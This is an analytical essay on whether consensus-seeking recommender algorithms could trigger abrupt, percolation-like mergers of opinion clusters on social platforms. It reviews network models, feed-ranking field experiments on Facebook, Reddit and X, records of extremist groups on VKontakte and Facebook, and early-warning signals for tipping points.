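Suppose opinions on five unrelated issues are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an opinion is extreme if it is within 0.05 of either end. Then 10 percent of people are extreme on any one issue, and about 41 percent are extreme on at least one of the five. But if each person's position is the average of their five opinions, only about 1 person in 60,000 is extreme. A platform that reduced each person's opinions to one score could therefore make pockets of extreme opinion appear or vanish by changing how it calculates the score.

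Extra dimensions also weaken the mechanism behind the jump. On a line, one missing link between neighbours separates everyone on its left from everyone on its right, so D'Souza and colleagues class percolation there as a jump at the very end of the process, when almost every link is in place. In two or more dimensions, other links can provide a way around a gap. *Explosive percolation in finite dimensions* (Li, Wang and Deng, 2024) gives the thresholds for higher-dimensional grids on which each point can link only to its nearest neighbours. These grids are a rough stand-in for a recommender that links people only if they agree closely on every issue.

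| Dimensions | Links per person at the threshold, random | Links per person at the threshold, product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.053 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.966 |
| 4 | 0.641 | 0.937 |
| 6 | 0.565 | 0.916 |
| No grid | 0.500 | 0.888 |

The transition is continuous in every row. With more dimensions, the threshold for random links between neighbors approaches that of a network in which anyone can link to anyone. Close matching on many issues would therefore delay the merger only slightly and would not make it abrupt.

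The number of issues also changes which people close matching disadvantages. With one issue, opinions lie on a line, and the alignment rule disadvantages people at the ends because their close neighbors are all on one side. Someone at the end on two issues has close neighbors in only a quarter of the surrounding space, and someone at the end on three has them in only an eighth. People who are extreme on every issue are the most disadvantaged, but there are very few of them if the issues are unrelated.

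Most of these effects disappear if opinions on different issues line up, because a person's view on one issue then predicts the rest. The surveys described earlier suggest that Americans' opinions increasingly line up in this way. Having several dimensions of opinion makes an abrupt merger less likely, but the effect is weaker in a country where politics is nearly one-dimensional.

### Authors adapt to the ranking

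In the 2019 model, each person has an opinion value that the algorithm reads but never changes. On a platform, people also learn what the algorithm favors. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that as rankings reward some messages, authors learn which ones spread, and this gradually changes the messages available to everyone. This could happen even if a single session with the feed changes nobody's mind.

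A small advantage in views can compound. Suppose that posts with broad appeal get 10 percent more views than other posts, and that in each round authors shift what they write in proportion to the views each kind received. Broad-appeal posts would then grow from 20 percent of the total to half in about 15 rounds. Clementson's commentary is about rankings that maximize engagement, but the same logic should apply to rankings that reward cross-group approval.

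If a recommender favours consensus, some partisan authors would learn to write posts that the other side can accept. More posts would then attract followers from both camps, connecting the camps early and making an abrupt merger less likely. Other authors might find that attacking a group both camps dislike works just as well, which would also connect the camps but would hardly make the platform less hostile.

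Adaptation also makes extreme pockets harder to measure. The 2019 model's starting distribution came from the news stories people shared. If users share milder stories because those get more views, their measured opinions move toward the middle even though their views have not changed. Users who refuse to adapt may lose their audience and leave, which removes them from the platform's data without making them less extreme.

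### When the result could still carry over

An abrupt merger that leaves extreme pockets behind remains possible on a real platform if four conditions hold together:

1. The ties in question are sparse enough that no giant cluster exists yet, as on a new platform or between political groups that share few members.
2. New ties avoid large clusters far more strongly than small ones, either because the recommender takes cluster size into account or because it matches people very closely along a single line of opinion.
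3. Ties are mostly mutual and last long enough to accumulate, and neither very popular accounts nor a stream of new users connects the clusters first.
4. People at the ends of the line get few ties from any source, including search, private groups and friends they already have.

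## What field experiments and platform records show

Researchers have tested several feeds designed to reduce division, but they measured people's attitudes, not the clusters people belong to. Records also show groups forming abruptly online, but on networks not known to have used consensus-seeking ranking. Each body of evidence is therefore relevant to only part of the prediction.

### A six-month test on three platforms

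Jonathan Stray and colleagues ran the most extensive test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. In it, 9,386 adults installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to a control group, which kept the platforms' own rankings, and one-seventh to each of five alternatives. They surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the election and just before the January inauguration.

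The main outcome was affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. Across all five alternative feeds, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own.

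| Feed | What it changed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | about −0.02 standard deviations, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042, significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | lower, not significant |
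| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044, significant |

The figure for the first feed comes from the Prosocial Design Network, which rates the evidence for such designs.

Add News, one of the two feeds with a significant effect, was designed to improve political knowledge, not primarily to seek consensus. It did not measurably improve that knowledge. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five feeds to Community Notes, had no clear effect. But it started a month later than the two feeds that promoted constructive posts, and it reached Facebook only two weeks before the election. The team also did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what each party would value. Diverse Approval's result is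 weak evidence against ranking by cross-group approval in general.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether opposing views repel people, the assumption on which the opinion models differ most. The Challenging Stereotypes feed filtered out strongly partisan posts and showed people posts that contradicted their expectations of each party. If such posts usually repelled people, polarization should have risen, but the estimated change was a slight decrease. Participants reported worse experiences on social media with this feed and with Add News, by 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations. Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X. A platform that adopted such a feed might therefore lose some of the users the feed was meant to bring together.

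All these effects are small, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one being statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level would be 40 percent. An earlier trial on X had a similar result, which makes the polarization finding more credible.

### Reducing and increasing hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed the feeds of American X users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of participants'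 feeds.

The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group, and had 1,256 participants in total. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Both lasted ten days, with these changes made only in the last seven.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were using X, but that difference had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment. Warmth was last measured in that survey, so the study does not show how long the change in warmth lasted.

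The two effects are about the same size, although the first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent and the second raised it by only 23 percent. If attitudes responded in proportion to exposure, the cut should have had about four times the effect of the increase. A disproportionate response could be a sign of a threshold, but the 95 percent intervals (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the cut and 0.2 to 4.8 for the increase) are too wide to rule out a proportional one.

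The feed with fewer hostile posts counts as consensus-seeking because it was meant to reduce division. But it tried to do this by hiding hostile posts, and did not introduce users to anyone new.

Stray and colleagues cite earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on polarization from limiting reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or restoring chronological order. Limiting like-minded sources comes closest to the 2019 model's diversity rule because it gives opposing views a larger share of the feed, but it changes exposure without adding links.

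### What X's own ranking promotes

A consensus-seeking feed would replace a ranking that already shapes contact between opponents. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X's ranking promoted with what 715 American users said they valued. For this observational study, they collected the users' feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to identify values such as tradition, caring and social order in each post.

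For each person, they then compared two rankings of 19 values. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's algorithm selected from those accounts tended to express values that users ranked lower. The average correlation between users' values and what the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

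This probably happens because people reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats tended to reply to posts at odds with their values, which could lead the algorithm to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. It also rests on usable engagement records from only 149 participants.

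*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found a similar conflict in the platform's earlier engagement ranking. The ranking selected political tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users were less likely to prefer them.

X may have changed since then. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in August 2026 that Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, said the company had cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts to about a tenth of their earlier level. The 2024 feeds still show that users can be exposed to disagreeable posts without a ranking that seeks consensus. For many users, such a ranking could replace hostile contact with milder contact.

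Turning on X's ranking also changed political opinions in a 2023 randomized experiment with nearly 5,000 American users. People who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks became more conservative on several issues, while switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed.

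This asymmetry resembles the hysteresis in some opinion models, but it could arise without a collective tipping point. People may have kept following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. If so, the change in exposure led to a change in links, which would let Johnson and colleagues' prediction apply to feed rankings. However, the algorithm in this experiment ranked posts by engagement, and affective polarization did not change.

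### Why these trials could not detect a threshold

The trials changed feeds for people scattered across huge networks. Stray and colleagues' experiment altered the feeds of about 6,700 people, roughly 1 in 40,000 American adults. If participants were spread at random, someone with 200 friends would have had about a 0.5 percent chance of knowing one. Even if every participant had formed ten new links because of the experiment, that would have added less than 0.0003 links per American adult.

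An abrupt merger during the experiment would also have been hard to notice, because it would have affected the treatment and control groups alike and canceled out when the two were compared. The researchers measured feelings toward parties, and none of their ten main outcomes counted links or clusters. Some feeds included posts from accounts that participants did not follow, so a few people probably made new connections, but the extension did not suggest friends or groups.

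Averages can also hide a change among a few people. Suppose a feed made 1 percent of participants 30 degrees colder toward the other party and left everyone else unchanged. The average would shift by only 0.3 degrees, a fifth of the effect Stray and colleagues found, so their experiment would probably have missed it.

A small effect on individuals is also compatible with a large collective one. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarization more, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts. Suppose that a shift in one person's attitude causes shifts in other people that add up to a fraction r of the original. Those people then influence others in turn, and the total effect is

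individual effect / (1 − r).

With an individual effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the total is 0.054 if r is 0.5 and 0.27 if r is 0.9. As r approaches 1, even a tiny change can spread through the whole population. A trial with scattered participants measures only the individual effect, so the same result could come from a platform far from a tipping point or close to one. In this case, the spreading effect would make people less polarized.

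### Pro-ISIS groups on VKontakte

Records of Islamic State (ISIS) supporters on VKontakte, a Russian social network, come closest to showing an abrupt grouping of extremists. On January 10, 2015, the platform had 59 active pro-ISIS groups with 21,881 followers. Manrique and Johnson used these data to test their model of linking by similarity. Some groups grew in sudden jumps. In one sample, groups went from zero to an average of about 200 follows, and the largest gain was nearly 1,000 follows in a single day.

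Nearly all these followers almost certainly belonged to one cluster already, so the jumps were changes in the popularity of groups inside it and do not show that separate clusters of extremists merged. The 21,881 followers had 48,605 follows among them, an average of 2.2 groups each. That is 26,724 more follows than one per person, and every follow beyond a person's first connects two groups. As few as 58 well-placed follows of this kind could connect all 59 groups.

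Manrique and Johnson instead modeled each group as the largest cluster in its own population of potential follows, equal in size to the group when moderators shut it down. Samples of 2 to 10 reproduced the general growth and some of the jumps. This test is lenient because random linking also produces noticeable jumps in populations this small. With 1,000 members, the scaling rule puts the largest jump at about a tenth of the network, ignoring a constant factor. A fit with a sample of 2 is also no evidence that similarity matters, because the alignment rule is then the same as random linking.

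Manrique and Johnson also consider a rival explanation. When VKontakte banned a group, its members may have moved together to another group or opened a new one. A new group would then be the old one under another name, while a move to an existing group would be a merger of sorts, but one caused by the ban. Manrique and Johnson argue that random grouping fits the abrupt growth less well than their model, but they conclude only that the model "cannot be discarded" as a possible mechanism.

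Follower records could help distinguish between the two explanations. If most of the accounts behind a jump had followed a group that was banned a few days earlier, migration would be the better explanation. If they came from many unconnected places, that would support the similarity model.

Manrique and Johnson do not identify any ranking or recommender that guided people to these groups. VKontakte's known intervention was to ban groups, which breaks up connections. The data therefore provide no evidence about a recommender tuned for consensus.

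### Gelation and the growth of extremist groups

Johnson's group has since modeled extremist support as gelation, the clumping process it had already applied to online extremism in 2017. *Multi-Species Cohesion* (Huo, Manrique and Johnson, 2024) divides a population into types. At each step, the model picks two people at random and merges their clusters with probability f if they are of the same type and ε if they are of different types.

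With only one type and f = 1, the model is the same as random linking, so it has no rule that limits the growth of large clusters.

With two types of equal size, a large cluster appears when

τ = 2/(f + ε),

where τ is twice the number of steps per person. If f is 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 lowers this threshold from 2 to 1. More mixing between types therefore brings the merger forward in time. But it does not change the number of links required. Only a fraction (f + ε)/2 of the attempted links succeed, so the threshold is always 0.5 successful links per person, as under random linking.

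The two-type version can also produce a kink in the growth curve, when one type starts to form a large cluster and the other joins in substantial numbers later. The kink smooths out as mixing increases. A recommender that made it easier for different kinds of people to connect would therefore bring the second type in earlier and make the second surge smaller.

Huo and colleagues fitted the two-type model to the membership of online anti-American jihadi groups, which rose suddenly and then grew with kinks in the curve. They argue that news events are an unlikely cause because the surges did not happen at the same time. The different timing makes a single event that affected every group less likely, but bans on different dates could still explain the surges by sending members to other groups at different times.

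The model also fits electronic trading, the training of AI systems and simulated space missions. This makes its fit to extremist groups less informative, because many processes can produce a sudden rise followed by a second one. Neither the model nor the explanation of the jihadi data includes consensus-seeking ranking.

### Wikipedia's merging topics and Facebook's group recommendations

The young language editions of Wikipedia are a clearer case of large clusters merging abruptly. Their separate topic groups joined within days. Random links would soon have joined groups that large, so editors must have linked mostly within topics, much as the alignment rule links similar people.

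This supports the idea that linking by similarity can set up a sudden merger in a small, young network. But no consensus-seeking ranking was involved, and articles have no political opinions, so the Wikipedia record cannot show whether a merger would leave pockets of extreme opinion behind.

According to a 2016 Facebook presentation, 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups came from the company's own recommendation tools. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the figure in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020). Facebook's internal research covers people using a recommender, but it does not cover mergers.

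If none of those people would have joined otherwise, recommendations multiplied the number of joins by about 2.8, which could take a sparse network of extremist groups past its percolation threshold. But some of them would have found the groups through friends or search, so the true effect was probably smaller.

The figure also doesn't show that the growth was abrupt, since extra joins can make a merger happen earlier without making it happen over a narrower range of link density. The presentation also predates Facebook's 2017 campaign to bring people together. The tools suggested groups that users were likely to join, and lowering division was not their stated objective. The finding is strong evidence that a recommender can add many links among people with extreme views, but it is not evidence that a consensus-seeking recommender does so.

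### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would have to follow clusters over time in a network sparse enough that they could still merge, such as political groups that share few members. The researchers would need to define "extreme opinion" and "link" beforehand, because the result can depend on both definitions.

For every new link, the researchers would record the sizes of the two largest clusters and the number of people in mid-sized clusters, since a buildup of these could form a powder keg. Monthly averages would be too coarse to catch an explosive merger.

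The researchers would then compare the growth with what random linking would produce, for example by replaying the history with the same number of links per person but random partners. The real network supports the prediction only if its giant cluster appears at a higher link density than in the replay and grows over a narrower range of densities. The researchers would also test the other half of the prediction by checking whether the real network has more people in extreme pockets than the replay at the same link density.

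The experiment would randomly assign whole communities to either the consensus-seeking system or the existing one, so that most of a participant's contacts were in the same condition. Communities with few outside ties would work best, because links between communities would spread effects between conditions. The number of communities would matter more than the number of people.

If the effect exists, it could be easy to detect. In a community of 10,000, the scaling rules predict a largest jump of about 5 percent of the network under random linking and 55 percent under the product rule. These figures leave out constant factors, but a few dozen communities in each condition would be enough to detect a difference anywhere near that size.

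Outside researchers could hardly run such a study with a browser extension. Only 3.7 percent of the people who completed Stray and colleagues' screening survey were in the final sample, and recruitment cost more than $400,000. An extension installed by a few percent of a community's members would leave most of its links unaffected. The platform would have to change the system for everyone in the chosen communities.

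Researchers also look for early-warning signals that a system is close to a tipping point. Near many tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow, and a rise in variance can be a warning. In a network, researchers can measure the variance of one person's opinion over time or of many people's opinions at one moment.

The second method needs less data but often fails. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) tested five standard signals on 40 networks, using models of epidemics, ecosystems, gene regulation and systems with two stable states. No signal was reliable across all networks and conditions. In some conditions the variance fell as the tipping point approached, because permanent differences between nodes masked the new fluctuations.

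One solution is to subtract each person's usual opinion value before calculating the variance. Suppose three people usually have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which then change to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The ordinary variance falls from 0.09 to 0.07, which looks reassuring. But the variance of the changes rises from 0 to 0.01, which shows that opinions have started to shift.

This adjusted variance usually rose more and more steeply before the tipping point. A statistical test detected the steepening in at least 85 percent of networks in eight of ten conditions, and in 60 percent in the worst condition. The signal also worked well when up to 80 percent of nodes were unobserved, so a platform might need to survey only a sample of users. But all these simulations ended in a tipping point, so the detection rates do not measure how often the signal would give a false alarm. The method also needs a baseline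 from a time when the system was far from tipping, and such a time is hard to identify on a real platform.

Tracking how pairs of people change together is unlikely to improve early warnings. In *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025) compared the variance of single nodes with the covariance between pairs, which measures how far two nodes fluctuate in step. Signals that used only variance generally performed better, both in small networks analyzed mathematically and in larger simulations.

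Both studies simulated changing states on fixed networks. Their signals could warn of a sudden shift in opinion but could miss a merger of clusters. In the 2019 model, opinions never change, so their variance would stay the same even as the whole network joined together.

To anticipate a merger, researchers would need to track the clusters themselves. Under random linking, a randomly chosen person's cluster has an average size of 1/(1 − c) below the threshold, where c is the average number of links per person. That average is 2 at a link density (c/2) of 0.25, 5 at 0.4 and 20 at 0.475, so it gives some warning before a giant cluster appears.

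Another possible signal is how much the largest cluster's size varies between runs of the same process, relative to its average. D'Souza and Nagler report that in ordinary continuous transitions this variation is large only near the threshold. In some explosive models it is large well before the threshold, and in one version of the size-cap model its peaks follow a regular pattern that can be used to predict when the giant cluster will appear. A platform's whole network has only one history, but a trial with many similar communities would provide the separate runs needed to measure this variation.
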